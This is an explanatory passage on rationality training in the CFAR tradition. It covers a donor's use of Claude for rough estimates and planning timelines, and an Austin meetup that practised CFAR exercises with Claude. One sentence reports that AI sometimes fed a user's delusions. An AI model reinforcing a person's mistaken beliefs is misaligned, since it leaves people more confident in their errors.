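Salamon's principle about time-scales is a reason not to live for decades as if in an emergency, but someone who thinks only two or three years remain could cite it as a reason to give up sleep and friends. Her point about slack still applies to them, because a tired researcher misses things even when the deadline is near.

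AI tools may also do some of the thinking that CFAR trains people to do. A donor who commented on Salamon's appeal expected that becoming more rational would usually involve people and AI systems working together from 2026 onward. The donor already found AI very good at rough numerical estimates, and had used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to make adjustable timelines for planning backwards from a goal. It had been less useful for Focusing. If this is typical, people need to practise estimating less and think more about which questions are worth estimating.

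The donor also said that AI sometimes helped them think and sometimes fed their delusions. People who can't tell the difference may become more confident in their mistakes as the tools improve, which strengthens the case for training that judgement.

Rationalists in Austin have tried using AI to do the training. In *Cafe Meetup 2/21*, Barta invited them to a café in February 2026 to practise CFAR's techniques with Claude, which could be used on the many occasions when no instructor is available. Another member, Chris Canal, had written files that teach Claude to take a person through each exercise. Unlike a manager or a housemate, Claude has no say over the person's job or home, so the person can refuse a session without putting either at risk. But Claude is available at any hour, which may be bad for people who can't stop examining themselves, because a human partner would eventually have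 to go home.
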